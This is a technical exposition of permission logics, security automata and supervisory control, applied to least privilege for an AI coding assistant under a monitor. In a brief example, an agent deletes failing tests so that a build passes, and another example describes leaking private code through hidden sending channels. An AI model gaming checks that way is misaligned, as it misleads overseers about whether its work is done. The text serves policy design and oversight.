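FreePerm considers only executions that reach the result in question. FreePerm(download ∪ copy)(has the disk version) is therefore true in *s*₁, because copying is the only way to get the disk version and copying is green. A FreePerm formula is also true whenever no execution reaches the result. For example, FreePerm(copy)(has the network version) is true because copying from the disk never produces the network version. A reviewer who wants to know that Alice can legitimately get something must therefore also check that ⟨α⟩φ is true. FreePerm(α)φ and ⟨α⟩φ together guarantee Perm(α)φ, but neither does alone.

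One of the axioms that Pucella and Weissman print for FreePerm seems to contain an error, as Alice's model shows. The axiom states that FreePerm(α)(φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to FreePerm(α)φ ∨ FreePerm(α)ψ, where ∨ means "or". Suppose α is download ∪ copy, φ is "has the network version" and ψ is "has the disk version". The left side is false because downloading is red, but the right side is true because FreePerm(α)ψ is true. Changing the "or" on the right side to "and" makes the axiom agree with the truth condition.

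For least privilege, Perm is the more useful operator, because a job is possible under a policy if some way of doing it is permitted. Pucella and Weissman remark that many computer applications don't need to distinguish Perm from FreePerm, and their own examples don't use FreePerm. Leaving it out is reasonable when a monitor blocks every red step, because an assistant that tried the network first would be refused and could then try the disk. Without such a monitor, FreePerm is the operator to check, since an AI agent chooses its own route and may choose the red one.

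### Free choice

The two operators correspond to two things people mean by "may". Csirmaz's *Multi-level permission*, which extends van der Meyden's logic, uses the example of someone who may mail a letter. In the usual logic of "or", permission to mail it implies permission to "mail it or destroy it". Perm behaves like this, because Perm(α ∪ β)φ is true whenever Perm(α)φ or Perm(β)φ is. But someone who hears "you may mail the letter or destroy it" will think they may choose either.

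Permission in the listener's sense is called **free-choice permission**, and it was a main reason for the logic. Van der Meyden (1990) wanted to represent legal rules in computer systems, and argued that standard modal logics (logics that add operators such as "necessarily" or "it is permitted that" to ordinary logic) can't express free-choice permission adequately. FreePerm(α ∪ β)φ requires both FreePerm(α)φ and FreePerm(β)φ. If an administrator told Alice that she "may download or copy the file" because Perm is true in the table, she could reasonably think she was allowed to download it. The administrator should tell her this only if FreePerm is true.

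An ordinary permission in an access matrix is close to a free-choice permission. If the developer's cell for project A's code contains "write", the developer decides what to write, and the monitor accepts any change. Such a permission can cover more than anyone intended. Meyer discusses a similar operator, under which an action is permitted if every way of doing it avoids a violation. This operator handles the letter example correctly, but it also makes permission to fire a gun imply permission to fire it while aiming at the president, because that is one way of firing a gun.

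Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa dealt with this in *Free choice and contextually permitted actions* (1996) by limiting which ways of doing an action count. If the context excludes "aiming at the president", permission to fire covers only the other ways of firing. The coding assistant needs a similar limit, because permission to comment on an issue, read as free choice, includes posting a comment that contains a paragraph of private code. However, somebody must still think of the dangerous ways of doing an action and exclude them.

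Csirmaz replaces the two colours with several levels of confidence. Each transition has a level, and a sequence gets the level of its weakest step (or, if the levels don't form a single ranking, the highest level that is no higher than any of its steps). One can then ask whether some way of getting the file reaches a given level, or whether every way does. If copying from the disk has level two and downloading has level one, Alice has a way to get the file at level two, but she doesn't have a free choice at that level. Several levels could express a preference between two permitted routes, which two colours can't. Csirmaz was interested in the axioms and left it to the reader to find convincing examples of the logic's usefulness.

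### When the policy is silent

Every transition in these logics is green or red. Written policies also leave things out, and an action that no rule mentions is neither permitted nor forbidden in so many words. A subject has **weak permission** to do something if no rule forbids it, and **strong permission** if a rule expressly grants it. (Meyer uses "strong permission" for the free-choice kind as well, but the two ideas are separate. A policy can expressly grant one way of getting a file and leave the other out.)

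In their work on conditional rules, Makinson and van der Torre called the weak kind negative permission and found two varieties of the strong kind, static and dynamic. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2024) extends all three to a large family of non-classical logics, including ones that tolerate inconsistent information. To see how the three differ, suppose a company's only rule about reading issues expressly permits the assistant to read them on weekdays.

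- **Negative:** the assistant may read issues on Sunday, because no rule forbids it.
- **Static:** the assistant may read issues on Wednesday but not on Sunday, because the express permission covers only weekdays.
- **Dynamic:** the company can't introduce a blanket ban on reading issues without contradicting the weekday permission, so reading is protected against such a ban. A ban on Sunday reading would contradict nothing.

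Static permission is the kind of permission a monitor needs to decide on a particular request. Dynamic permission is for whoever revises the rules, because it limits what they can forbid while keeping the existing permissions.

Denial by default depends on strong permission. If the team forgets to add project C to the policy, no rule forbids the assistant from reading it, so the assistant has weak permission. Only a monitor that requires strong permission will block the read.

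Least privilege needs strong permission too, because when a subject has only weak permission to do something, nobody has judged whether the job requires it. The company could write a prohibition for each new resource, but it would always have to do so before anybody used the resource.

Another way to get the same effect is to forbid everything that the policy doesn't grant. Weak and strong permission then coincide, because every action is either granted or forbidden. Policy sets work this way, since any transition outside the set is red. Pucella and Weissman observe that most logics for policies make the same assumption, but they see a use for a third status, neither permitted nor forbidden. If two policies govern the same system and one doesn't mention an action, the combined policy can follow the other. If unmentioned actions are forbidden, the two policies conflict.

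### Rules with conditions

A real system has too many transitions to list one by one. If each of 50 repositories can be assigned to the assistant or not, there are more than a quadrillion combinations of assignments, and the rest of the system multiplies the number of states further. Practical policy languages therefore use rules that apply in every state that satisfies a condition.

Gelfond and Lobo introduced AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, in 2008 for agents acting in a changing environment. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (Inclezan, 2023) describes the language and a tool for finding faults in policies written in it. A basic rule has the form "permitted(*e*) if *cond*", where *e* is a single action and *cond* is a list of facts about the current state. A prohibition uses ¬permitted(*e*) instead.

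The following rule would suit the coding assistant:

`permitted(read_issues(R)) if assigned(R)`

*R* stands for any repository. Suppose the developer has asked for a summary of project A's issues, so that assigned(A) is true in the current state and assigned(B) is not. Substituting A for *R* makes the condition true, so the policy permits the assistant to read A's issues. Substituting B makes the condition false, so the rule neither permits nor forbids reading B's issues. If the developer later assigns project B, the same rule permits the assistant to read B's issues without a change to the policy.

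Now add a prohibition, `¬permitted(read_code(R)) if private(R)`, and suppose that B is private and A is not. AOPL allows an agent to do several things at once, so Gelfond and Lobo define compliance for a set of simultaneous actions:

- The set is **strongly compliant** if the policy permits every action in it.
- It is **weakly compliant** if the policy forbids none of them.
- It is **non-compliant**, in Inclezan's statement of the definition, if the policy forbids every one of them.

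While A is assigned and B is not, the two rules give these results:

| What the assistant does | Strongly compliant | Weakly compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads A's issues** | yes | yes | no |
| **Reads A's code** | no | yes | no |
| **Reads B's code** | no | no | yes |
| **Reads A's issues and B's code at once** | no | no | no |

For a single action, the first two kinds of compliance match strong and weak permission. Reading A's code is only weakly compliant, because no rule applies to it, so a monitor that denies by default must refuse it. The pair of actions in the last row is neither weakly compliant nor non-compliant, because the policy forbids one of the actions but not both. A monitor that blocked only non-compliant sets would therefore let the assistant read B's private code as long as it did something permitted at the same moment. Requiring strong compliance prevents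 this.

Rules in AOPL can also have exceptions. In one of Gelfond and Lobo's examples, a military officer may not command a mission they authorised, but a colonel may. If both rules are strict, they contradict each other when a colonel authorises a mission. The policy's author can instead mark each rule with "normally" and state that the colonel's rule takes precedence. If the author forgets to state the precedence, the policy has two consistent readings, one that permits the colonel to take command and one that forbids it. By the definitions above, taking command is then weakly but not strongly compliant, so a monitor that denies by default refuses it here too.

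The same device can make denial the policy's default. For each action, the policy's author adds a rule that the action is normally not permitted. A strict permission, such as the one for reading issues, overrides the default wherever its condition is true, and the default forbids the action everywhere else. If all permissions are strict and the other rules do not contradict each other, the policy either permits or forbids every action, so weak and strong compliance are the same.

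That makes silence safe, but it can also hide a mistake. If the author left out a permission that the job requires, the assistant will fail. Inclezan's tool therefore looks for actions about which a policy yields no decision, and reports whether each has no rule or only rules whose conditions are false. In the example, reading A's code has a rule whose condition is false, while deleting a repository has no rule. The author can then decide whether either omission was deliberate, which is easier before adding a general denial than after.

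AOPL also has rules for obligations, but being obliged to do something doesn't make it permitted. If a superior orders an officer to command a mission that the officer authorised, one rule requires the officer to take command and another forbids it. Gelfond and Lobo did not cover such conflicts, but Inclezan's tool reports them. A company could easily create one for the coding assistant by requiring it to log every issue it reads but giving it no permission to write to the log. Even with permission to read issues, the assistant could then do its job only by breaking the logging rule.

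## Least privilege written as a formula

An AOPL policy determines what the coding assistant may do under the current rules. Least privilege also depends on what would be possible under other rules, because a permission is unnecessary only if the job could still be done without it. A formula for the principle therefore has to refer to more than the current policy. Pucella and Weissman designed their logic to compare policies this way, and least privilege is one of their three main examples. The others are a library considering a rule change and a company choosing between two health insurers.

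### Changing the policy inside a formula

In this logic, a formula is true or false at a model *M*, a state *s* and a policy set *P*. The model lists the states, the facts true in each state, and the transitions each action can cause. *P* determines which of the transitions possible from *s* are permitted.

Van der Meyden's operators Perm and FreePerm depend on the policy set but never change it. Pucella and Weissman add two operators that do:

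- Grant(ρ₁, ρ₂)φ is true if φ becomes true, or stays true, when we add to *P* every transition from a state where ρ₁ is true to a state where ρ₂ is true.
- Revoke(ρ₁, ρ₂)φ is true if φ becomes true, or stays true, when we remove all those transitions from *P*.

The real policy stays as it is. Such a formula describes what would be true if somebody made the change, which is what the librarian in their example wants to know. Alice has a junior library card and asks for an adult card so that she can read philosophy. Before agreeing, the librarian can test each action α with this formula:

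¬Perm(α)true ∧ Grant(true, "Alice acted as an adult")Perm(α)true

The left half means that Alice currently has no permitted way of doing α. The right half means that she would have one if the policy permitted every step that ends with her having acted as an adult. If the formula is true in some state when α is "enter the erotic literature section", the librarian may prefer to get Alice her philosophy books another way.

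Grant(ρ₁, ρ₂) permits any step that starts where ρ₁ is true and ends where ρ₂ is true. Unlike a rule in AOPL, it doesn't name an action. Suppose the coding assistant has to fix a failing build, and the policy permits nothing at first. Grant("build failing", "build passing") then permits the assistant to repair the code in one step.

Not every sequence with the same endpoints is permitted, as with Alice's journey home from school by way of the docks. Suppose the assistant deletes the failing tests and then reruns the build. The sequence begins with a failing build and ends with a passing one, but the build is still marked as failing until the rerun. Because the deletion leads from one failing state to another, Grant does not add it to the policy set, and the sequence stays red.

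However, if the assistant had a single action that deleted the tests and reran the build, Grant would permit it. The condition on the result has to exclude that shortcut, for example by requiring "build passing and tests intact".

The conditions ρ₁ and ρ₂ can mention only facts about a state, not other permissions. Pucella and Weissman note that this makes it hard to express, for example, a rule that whoever may download a file from the network may also copy it from a disk. They believe the restriction doesn't affect anything fundamental. *A reduction from DLP to PDL* (2005) later extended van der Meyden's logic with updates that can depend on the current policy set.

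Because Grant and Revoke can appear anywhere in a formula, the policy can also change halfway through a sequence of actions. Pucella and Weissman describe a university where nobody may pass the thesis defence without completing certain minor requirements. The university moves this check to an earlier exam and drops it from the defence. Under either policy alone, every student who passes the defence has met the requirements. But a student who takes the exam under the old policy and defends under the new one can avoid them. The formula for this case has the form

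Perm(pass exam) *Change* Perm(pass defence)(requirements not met),

where *Change* stands for the Grant and Revoke operators that turn the old policy into the new one. A company could make the same mistake by moving an approval check from the end of an agent's task to the beginning while some tasks were already running.

### Two formulas for the principle

To write least privilege in the logic, Pucella and Weissman need a way to refer to a specific policy set. They assume that every state *s* has a description ρₛ that is true only in *s*. Grant(ρₛ, ρₜ) then adds only the transition from *s* to *t*. For a policy set *L*, they write Pol*L*(φ) for φ preceded by one such Grant for every transition in *L*.

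The job is also a formula. Their example is Perm(edit user's own files)true, which means that users have a permitted way of editing their own files. Pucella and Weissman then give two versions of least privilege, called the removal formula and the size formula below:

- **Removal formula:** Pol*L*(*job* ∧ ⋀ Revoke(ρₛ, ρₜ)¬*job*), where the large ∧ means "and" over every transition (*s*, *t*) in *L*. The job is possible under *L*, and becomes impossible if we remove any one transition.
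- **Size formula:** Pol*L*(*job*) ∧ ⋀ Pol*P*(¬*job*), where the large ∧ covers every policy set *P* with fewer transitions than *L*. The job is possible under *L* and impossible under every set with fewer members.

These formulas are meant to capture a minimal set and a smallest set. Pucella and Weissman call the principle "a bit tricky" because it has at least these two interpretations. They think it matters more that their logic can express both than which one is chosen.

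Alice's model of downloading a file from the network or copying it from a disk shows how the formulas should work. Her job is Perm(download ∪ copy)(has the file). If she starts in *s*₁, where she wants the file, and the policy permits nothing except what is in *L*, the results are:

| Steps in *L* | Job possible? | Removal formula | Size formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| **none** | no | false | false |
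| **copy** | yes | true | true |
| **download** | yes | true | true |
| **download and copy** | yes | false | false |

The set with two steps fails under both formulas, since either step is enough by itself. Downloading alone passes, as does copying alone, although the policy in Pucella and Weissman's story restricts use of the network. Neither formula includes that restriction, because it is not part of the job.

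The two formulas disagree if one route takes more steps than the other. Suppose Alice has to fetch the disk from a storeroom before she can copy the file. The set containing "fetch" and "copy" passes the removal formula, because she needs both steps to get the file from the disk. It fails the size formula, which selects the network route only because downloading takes one step.

A policy set is also much finer-grained than a list of permissions. A permission to read project A's issues covers one transition for every state in which the assistant could read them, but *L* might contain only one of these. In the earlier task of reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message, the minimal policy set has three transitions. It excludes reading the file again after changing the setting, because that is a fourth transition. So a minimal policy set already works like Yu and colleagues' lease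 per step, provided that the states record how far the task has progressed.

Real systems rarely offer permissions for single transitions. A company that can grant only whole permissions would have to test *L* against the policy sets that those permissions can produce. To test one permission, it would have to start from nothing and grant all the others, because revoking all of that permission's transitions might also revoke some that another permission authorises.

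### What the formulas require as printed

The results in Alice's table assume a particular starting point, but the formulas in the paper do not. Pucella and Weissman write *M* ⊨ before each formula, which by their definition means that the formula is true at every state of the model and for every starting policy set. Both requirements cause problems that Pucella and Weissman do not discuss. The following argument derives these problems from the paper's definitions.

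In *s*₂, Alice already has the network version of the file, and the model contains no further step for her to take. Perm(download ∪ copy)(has the file) is therefore false there under any policy, so no policy set in the table passes either formula at every state. Restating the job as "if Alice wants the file, she has a permitted way to get it" doesn't help. The restated job is true in *s*₂ under every policy, because she no longer wants the file, but the removal formula requires it to become false when we remove a transition.

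The same thing happens with Pucella and Weissman's own example. Suppose a user can edit files in both states *s* and *t*. A sufficient policy set must include an editing transition from each state. Removing the one from *s* leaves editing possible in *t*, so the removal formula is false in *t*. The size formula is also false in *t*, because a single transition from *t* is enough to allow editing there.

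The starting policy set raises a separate problem even when we consider only one state. Grant adds transitions to those that the policy already permits, so Pol*L* produces *L* only if the starting set is empty or lies inside *L*. Call the starting set *Q*, and suppose that extra permissions never make the job impossible. This is true of any job that is just a Perm formula. The removal formula then requires the following:

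1. The job must be possible under *Q* ∪ *L* for every *Q*. If *Q* is empty, this means that *L* is sufficient.
2. For each transition *x* in *L*, the job must be impossible under *Q* ∪ *L* without *x*, again for every *Q*. If *Q* contains every transition, this means that the job is impossible even when the policy permits everything except *x*.
3. Every sufficient set must therefore contain *x*. If one did not, we could add everything else except *x* to it, and the job would still be possible.
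4. So *L* is sufficient and all its members are indispensable, which makes it the least set.

The converse is also true. If *L* is the least set, then *Q* ∪ *L* is always sufficient, and a set that lacks even one member of *L* never is. At a fixed state, the removal formula as printed therefore holds exactly when *L* is the least set, although Pucella and Weissman describe it as a test that no transition in *L* can be removed.

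Alice's model shows the difference in *s*₁. Let *L* contain only copying and let *Q* contain only downloading. If we add copying and then remove it, downloading remains, so Alice can still get the file. The formula is false for this *Q*, so *L* fails. The set containing only downloading fails for the same reason, with copying and downloading swapped. No set passes, because Alice's job has no least set. If the file were available only on the disk, the set containing only copying would pass.

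The size formula has a worse flaw, because no non-empty policy set *L* can satisfy it, whatever the job is. If *L* is not empty, the empty set is one of the policy sets with fewer members. Granting the empty set changes nothing, so the formula requires the job to be impossible under *Q* itself, for every *Q*, including when *Q* is *L*. But the first part of the formula requires the job to be possible under *L*.

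Excluding the empty set from the comparison would not fix this in general. If *L* has two or more transitions and extra permissions never block the job, any set with one transition causes the same contradiction, because the job is still possible when that set is added to *L*.

### Starting from a fixed state with nothing permitted

Both problems disappear if we evaluate the formulas at one initial state, *s*₀, with an empty starting set. Pol*L* then produces exactly *L*, and the size formula is true of exactly the smallest sets. If extra permissions never block the job, the removal formula is also true of exactly the minimal sets. All these conditions hold in Alice's table.

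The logic can express this repair itself. Every state satisfies "true", so Revoke(true, true) removes all transitions from the policy set. If F is either of the two formulas, the repaired version is

*M* ⊨ ρₛ₀ ⇒ Revoke(true, true)F,

where ρₛ₀ is the description of the initial state. At every other state the formula is true automatically, and at *s*₀ it no longer matters which policy set we start from. This is probably close to what Pucella and Weissman had in mind, since they introduce *L* as the whole set of policies that Alice, who in this example is the application's designer, has created.

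Some jobs concern more than one state, such as letting users edit their files at all times. The job must then include this requirement explicitly. If *any* stands for a choice among all the basic actions, [*any*\*]Perm(edit)true means that editing is permitted in every state the system can reach from *s*₀. Removing the only editing transition from one reachable state makes this false at *s*₀, as the removal formula requires.

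The starting set also affects comparisons between two policies. In Pucella and Weissman's insurance example, a company cares about certain benefits and suspects that Blue Cross Blue Shield permits every one of them that Aetna permits. Pucella and Weissman test this with *M* ⊨ PolA(φ) ⇒ PolB(φ), where φ describes a benefit, A is Aetna's policy set and B is Blue Cross's. The policy language Cedar now has its own tools for comparing policies.

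Suppose a free flu shot takes two steps, seeing a doctor and getting the injection. Aetna permits only the first step and Blue Cross permits neither, so neither insurer provides the shot and the company's suspicion is correct. But if the starting set contains the second step, adding Aetna's policies makes the shot available and adding Blue Cross's does not, so the test fails. Putting Revoke(true, true) before both PolA and PolB also fixes this.

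### Jobs that include prohibitions

The repaired removal formula tests transitions one at a time. That is enough when extra permissions never block the job, but a job may include prohibitions. Suppose a company publishes summaries of its issues on two websites and wants them to stay consistent. The assistant must be able to read issues, and it must be able either to post on both sites or to post on neither. With *a* and *b* for the two kinds of posting, the job is:

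Perm(read)true ∧ ((Perm(*a*)true ∧ Perm(*b*)true) ∨ (¬Perm(*a*)true ∧ ¬Perm(*b*)true))

Let *L* permit all three actions in the initial state. Removing permission to read makes the job impossible, and removing permission for only one kind of posting breaks the consistency rule, so *L* satisfies the removal formula. But the assistant could do the job with only permission to read, because removing both kinds of posting, *a* and *b*, satisfies the consistency rule.

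The size formula detects this, because the set that permits only reading has fewer members. The removal formula would detect it only if we tested removing every non-empty combination of transitions in *L*. Three transitions have seven such combinations, and ten have 1,023.

The rule about posting may not belong in the job. A company could instead treat it as a separate condition on every policy, and judge need solely by what the assistant has to accomplish. The job would then be Perm(read)true, and the removal formula would reject *L* after a single test. This is easier to check, but it works only if someone can separate what the assistant must be able to do from what it must not do.

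### What the states leave out

Neither formula can detect an unnecessary action if the model doesn't distinguish it from a necessary one. If downloading and copying led Alice to the same state, the single transition between the two states would be the least set for her job. The policy set containing it would pass both repaired formulas, even though it would also let her use the network.

The library example avoids the problem by recording the action in the resulting state. "Alice acted as an adult" is true in a state exactly when every transition into it comes from an action on the adult card's list. Pucella and Weissman assume for simplicity that a state's incoming transitions are either all on the list or all off it, and note that a model can be rebuilt to meet this condition. Rebuilding it means splitting in two any state that Alice can reach both ways.

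Each distinction makes the model larger. If every state records which of 40 tools the assistant used last, the model may need up to 40 times as many states. A reviewer who leaves out a distinction to keep the model small may approve an action without knowing it.

### Proving and checking the formulas

Pucella and Weissman also provide axioms for proving facts about policies without building a model. One axiom states that granting one set of permissions and then revoking another has the same result as revoking first and then granting only the permissions that the revocation would not have removed. They claim that the system is sound (every formula it proves is valid) and complete (it proves every valid formula). The published paper only outlines the proof and leaves the details to a longer version.

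The system as printed cannot be sound, because of the axiom in which FreePerm(α)(φ ∨ ψ) is equivalent to FreePerm(α)φ ∨ FreePerm(α)ψ. The error is more serious than a wrong answer about Alice's file. Together with the other axioms, it makes everything possible permitted:

1. No execution ends in a state where "false" is true, so another axiom gives FreePerm(α)false for every action α.
2. The printed axiom then gives FreePerm(α)(φ ∨ false) for any result φ, because one side of its "or" is already true.
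3. Since "φ or false" means the same as φ, this gives FreePerm(α)φ.
4. A further axiom derives Perm(α)φ from FreePerm(α)φ and ⟨α⟩φ. So if Alice can get a result by doing α, the system proves that she has a permitted way to do so.

With "and" in place of "or", step 2 no longer follows. Pucella and Weissman's copy of the paper has the same "or" as the publisher's, so the publisher probably did not introduce it. Two other works support the correction. *The paradoxes of permission* (Gabbay, Gammaitoni and Sun, 2013) restates van der Meyden's condition for free-choice permission. That condition requires "and", because every execution that ends in φ or ψ is permitted exactly when every execution that ends in φ is permitted and every execution that ends in ψ is permitted. Csirmaz's complete system for several levels of permission also leads to "and".

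A smaller mismatch concerns repetition. The action read\* includes reading zero times, which should require no permission. This fits one of the axioms, under which there is a permitted way of achieving any result that is already true. But the paper's definition represents zero repetitions as a transition from *s* to itself, which is green only if the policy set contains it. An assistant that had already read all the issues would then need permission to do nothing, and the removal formula would count that permission as necessary. Csirmaz avoids the problem by giving the empty step a higher level than any other.

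A reviewer who has a model of the system can test formulas on it without using the axioms. Pucella and Weissman state that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a formula is true at a given state of a finite model, under a given policy set. The time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sizes of the model, the policy set and the formula. This result is encouraging for the removal formula, which needs only one test for each transition in *L*.

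The size formula, by contrast, has a separate part for every policy set with fewer members than *L*. If the model has 40 possible transitions and *L* contains ten of them, there are about 374 million such sets. The algorithm is still fast relative to the formula's length, but that length can grow exponentially with the number of transitions.

For some jobs, a reviewer can find a smallest set of transitions without writing out the formula. If Alice has to reach one result and may use any sequence of steps, the transitions on a shortest route form a smallest set, and standard algorithms find shortest routes quickly. If she must be able to reach several results from the same initial state, the routes may share transitions. Finding the fewest transitions is then a form of the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the smallest network connecting given points and, like the hitting set problem, is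 NP-hard.

Even a polynomial-time check can be impractical when the model is very large. Representing every possible assignment of the developer's 50 repositories would alone make the coding assistant's model far too large. To use the formulas, a reviewer would have to omit or merge most of the states while keeping separate any actions that the policy should treat differently.

Someone designing a policy before the system exists has a harder problem. They may want to know whether their requirements are consistent, meaning that *some* model, state and policy set make the formula true. Pucella and Weissman show that if a formula with *n* symbols can be true, it is true in some model with at most 2 to the power *n*² states. A procedure can therefore guess a model of that size and check it, which puts the problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems that a procedure allowed to guess can solve in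 exponential time. They suspected that the problem could be solved in exponential time without guessing, and later work confirmed this. For van der Meyden's original logic, *A reduction from DLP to PDL* established the same bound by translating permission formulas into ordinary dynamic logic, so existing methods for dynamic logic can be used on policies.

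## Permissions that depend on what has already happened

A policy set can treat two steps differently only if the states around them differ, so a rule about the past, such as "no sending after reading a secret", needs states that record the past. Suppose the coding assistant posts progress updates on a public page in the morning and reads private code in the afternoon to answer a question from the developer. The updates can't leak the code, because the assistant had not read it when it posted them.

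No fixed grant permits this day's work and still prevents a leak:

| Fixed grant | Morning updates | Afternoon reading | Posting after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **neither** | no | no | no |
| **send** | yes | no | no |
| **read** | no | yes | no |
| **read and send** | yes | yes | yes |

The company must give up part of the work or accept that the assistant can post what it has read. A history-dependent rule avoids this choice by letting the assistant post only until it reads the secret. Parkinson and colleagues' "sticky" properties work the same way, blocking a dangerous combination of permissions even when the agent never holds them all at once.

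### A monitor with two states

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), writes this rule as a **security automaton**. It consists of a set of states *Q*, some of them initial, a set *I* of possible steps, and a function δ that gives the states the automaton may move to from a given state on a given step. It rejects a run as soon as it has nowhere to move. The example needs two states:

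- **Nothing read:** reading the secret moves the automaton to "secret read". Any other step leaves it where it is.
- **Secret read:** any step except sending leaves the automaton where it is. Sending has no transition.

A monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and passes it each step the program is about to take. If the automaton can move, the program goes ahead. If not, the monitor stops the program. Here are two runs:

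| Step | Run 1 | Automaton | Run 2 | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | send | nothing read | send | nothing read |
| **2** | send | nothing read | read secret | secret read |
| **3** | read secret | secret read | edit notes | secret read |
| **4** | edit notes | secret read | send | rejected |

Both runs contain the same four steps in a different order. A fixed grant that permits one of them therefore permits the other.

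Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that the automaton's definition of sending must include them all. For the assistant, these might include opening an issue, pushing code to a public repository, and fetching a web address that contains part of the secret.

Once the assistant has read the private code, the rule also forbids harmless messages such as "back in ten minutes", because it restricts kinds of action. The monitor records that the assistant has read the code, but not whether a particular message depends on it.

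A security automaton can have far more than two states. Schneider expresses an entire access matrix as an automaton whose state holds the current matrix and some of whose steps change it. Only a subject with a control right over a resource may grant or remove other subjects' rights to it. Ordinary access control is therefore a special case of permissions that depend on history, where the relevant history is who has granted what to whom.

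### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider defines a security policy very broadly, as any condition on the set of runs that a system can produce. He then considers monitors that watch a program's steps and can stop it, but can't examine its code or predict what it will do. A rule that such a monitor can enforce must meet three requirements:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs.
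2. If a finite run breaks the rule, every continuation of that run breaks it too. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule has already broken it after finitely many steps.

Rules that meet all three are **safety properties**, which state that some bad thing never happens. "No sending after reading a secret" is one, and Basin (2012) places history-based access control in general in this class. The logic that permitted murder followed by jail fails the second requirement because it forbids a run that ends with the murder but permits the same run once the murderer is in jail, so a monitor would have to let the murder happen and wait to see whether jail follows.

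Three of Schneider's other examples show where the limits lie:

- **Information flow:** whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. That is a fact about other runs, so the rule fails the first requirement. A monitor can only enforce something stricter, such as the ban on all sending.
- **Eventual access:** "nobody waits forever for the printer" fails the third requirement, because after any finite wait the person might still get the printer.
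- **Access within a minute:** this is a safety property, since a wait of 61 seconds has already broken it. But the monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the program does not stop the clock.

A monitor that can insert steps on the program's behalf, or suppress a step and let the program continue, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

### Why least privilege is not such a rule

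Schneider presents application-specific rules as a way to serve least privilege, because a richer notion of "minimum access" separates necessary actions from unnecessary ones more precisely. For example, the smallest fixed grant for the assistant's day, read and send, also permits posting after reading, which the history-dependent rule forbids. A company that can use history may therefore fit permissions to the job more closely than any fixed set would.

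But a monitor can't enforce least privilege itself. Removing runs from a system never breaks a rule that judges each run separately, so a monitor that blocks every step complies with all such rules. Removing runs can break least privilege, however, because a least-privilege policy must still permit the job. If a policy satisfies least privilege for summarising issues, removing every run in which the assistant finishes a summary makes it too narrow for that job.

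The same conclusion follows from a single run. Suppose the assistant reads the issues, writes the summary and stops. This run can occur under a policy that permits only those steps, and also under one that lets the assistant delete the repository. Only the narrower policy satisfies least privilege, but the monitor observes the same steps under both. To tell the policies apart, a reviewer has to check what else each one permits and whether the job could be done without it. Schneider's monitors can't do this because they have no information about other possible runs.

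Even the full set of runs that a grant permits may not be enough to determine whether the grant is least. If the provider introduces a narrower permission, a grant that was the narrowest available stops being least, although it permits exactly the same runs as before. Someone therefore has to compare the policy with the available alternatives before the monitor starts work. Once they have established that the policy is least, the monitor can enforce it like any other.

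### The most permissive safe behaviour

In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham study a supervisor that watches a system and, after each event, decides which events to disable next. The supervisor can disable only some events, called controllable events, and a machine breaking down is not one of them.

Let a behaviour be a set of runs that contains every beginning of each of its runs. A behaviour *K* is **controllable** if no uncontrollable event can take the system out of it. Formally, if *s* is a run in *K*, and an uncontrollable event *u* can occur in the system after *s*, then the run *su* is also in *K*. A supervisor that can observe every event can keep the system within any controllable behaviour.

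Now take two behaviours, *K*₁ and *K*₂, that are both controllable and safe, and combine their runs.

1. Every run in the combination comes from *K*₁ or *K*₂, so it is safe.
2. If an uncontrollable event follows a run from *K*₁, the longer run is still in *K*₁. The same is true of *K*₂. The combination is therefore controllable.

The same argument applies to any number of behaviours, so we can combine all the safe behaviours that a supervisor can maintain. The result is the **most permissive safe behaviour**, which contains all the others.

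Suppose the assistant doesn't send messages directly but puts them in a queue, and a mail server delivers them when it is ready. The monitor can block reading and queuing, but not delivery. If the rule is that nothing may leave after the assistant has read the secret, waiting for a forbidden delivery would be too late. The most permissive safe behaviour is:

| Situation | Read the secret | Queue a message |
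|---|---|---|
| **Nothing read, queue empty** | permitted | permitted |
| **Nothing read, message waiting** | blocked until delivery | permitted |
| **Secret read, queue empty** | permitted | blocked |

The fourth situation, in which the assistant has read the secret and a message is waiting, never arises. Blocking fewer actions would make it possible, and any further restriction would forbid something harmless.

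This argument requires permissions that can depend on past actions. With fixed grants, "read" and "send" are each safe alone but unsafe together, so there is no single most permissive safe grant. Combining the two sets of allowed runs is safe because every run still only reads or only sends, whereas granting both permissions also allows runs that mix reading and sending.

A least sufficient policy may still not exist, as with Alice's two ways of getting a file. Although combining safe behaviours keeps them safe, the behaviours that all sufficient policies allow may not be enough to do the job.

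The most permissive safe behaviour is also a poor substitute for least privilege. It permits everything that the safety rule doesn't require the monitor to block, so an assistant that only has to summarise issues could also rename every file in the project. It is useful as an outer limit. If a supervisor can enforce the safety rule and still leave the assistant a way to finish its job, the most permissive safe behaviour includes that way, and a reviewer can then look for a narrower one.

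There also may not be a most permissive safe behaviour when the monitor can't observe everything. Suppose the monitor gives the assistant a token for the private code but can't observe when the assistant uses it. The assistant may have read the secret at any point after receiving the token, so the monitor has to block all sending from then on. It could issue the token after one message or after two. The first option lets the assistant read the code after one message, and the second lets it send a second message. Neither option permits everything the other does, and no safe option permits everything both do, because the assistant could then read the code after the first message and still send the second.

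### Requests that change later permissions

Many policy languages can base a decision on recorded facts but can't express how those facts change. *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) gives the example of a company that requires two different managers for each payment, one to initiate it and one to authorise it. A policy in such a language can check whether somebody has initiated the payment, but program code outside the policy has to record who did, and policy authors can't easily revise or analyse that code.

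In their logic, a rule also states how the recorded facts change when it is used. For instance, a film shop lets a customer play a purchased film twice. Buying the film adds the fact "bought". The first play requires "bought" and the absence of "played once", and adds "played once". The second play requires "played once" and the absence of "played twice", and adds "played twice". After that, neither rule for playing applies, so the customer has used up the permission.

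Becker, in *Specification and Analysis of Dynamic Authorisation Policies* (2009), extends this approach. In his language, the second half of the payment policy is:

`auth(x,p) ← isMgr(x), ¬∃z(authorised(z,p)), initiated(y,p), ¬initiated(x,p), +authorised(x,p)`

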